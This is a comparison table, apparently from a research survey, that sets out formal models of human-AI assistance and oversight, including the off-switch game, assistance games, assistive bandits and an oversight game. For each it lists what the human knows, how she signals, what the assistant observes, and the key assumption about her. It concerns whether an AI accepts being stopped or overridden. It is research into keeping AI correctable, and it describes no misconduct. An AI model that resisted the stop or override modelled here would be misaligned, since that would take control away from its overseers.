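| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The value of the proposed action | Allow or stop, when asked | Nothing that she doesn't know | Her answer depends on the true value, with or without noise |
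| Signaling game (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*) | One or more utility functions | A set of choices; in some versions, "I can't compare these" or a shutdown command | Her message | Her utilities exist before anyone asks about them |
| Partially observable assistance game (Emmons and colleagues) | θ and her own observations | Whatever the assistant can observe of her actions | Its own observations | She knows the value of every outcome and what each cue indicates |
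| Partially observable off-switch game (Garber and colleagues) | Her own observation, which includes her preferences | Allow or stop, plus a message if the rules permit | Its own observation and any message | She knows every payoff and probability |
| Assistive bandit (Chan and colleagues) | The rewards she has experienced | Which option she proposes | Her proposals, but not the rewards | She perceives each reward correctly |
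| House building (*AssistanceZero*) | The blueprint | Whatever her building shows | The structure and her actions | The blueprint fixes the value of every block |
| Effective empowerment (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*) | Her own reward, which the assistant never learns | Nothing about her goal | The state and her actions | The proof assumes that she pursues a reward with some noise |
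| Super-policy (Wang and colleagues) | Something about the situation that the machine can't see | Her intended action | Its own data and her intended action | She can be wrong about values, but the records must measure the reward |
| Online assistance game (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | A new θ in each round | Whatever her actions signal | Her action, then the reward | She knows each new θ and plans for both players |
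| Oversight game (Tong) | Her own values | Approval or an override | The risks of the situation | She knows the value of every outcome |
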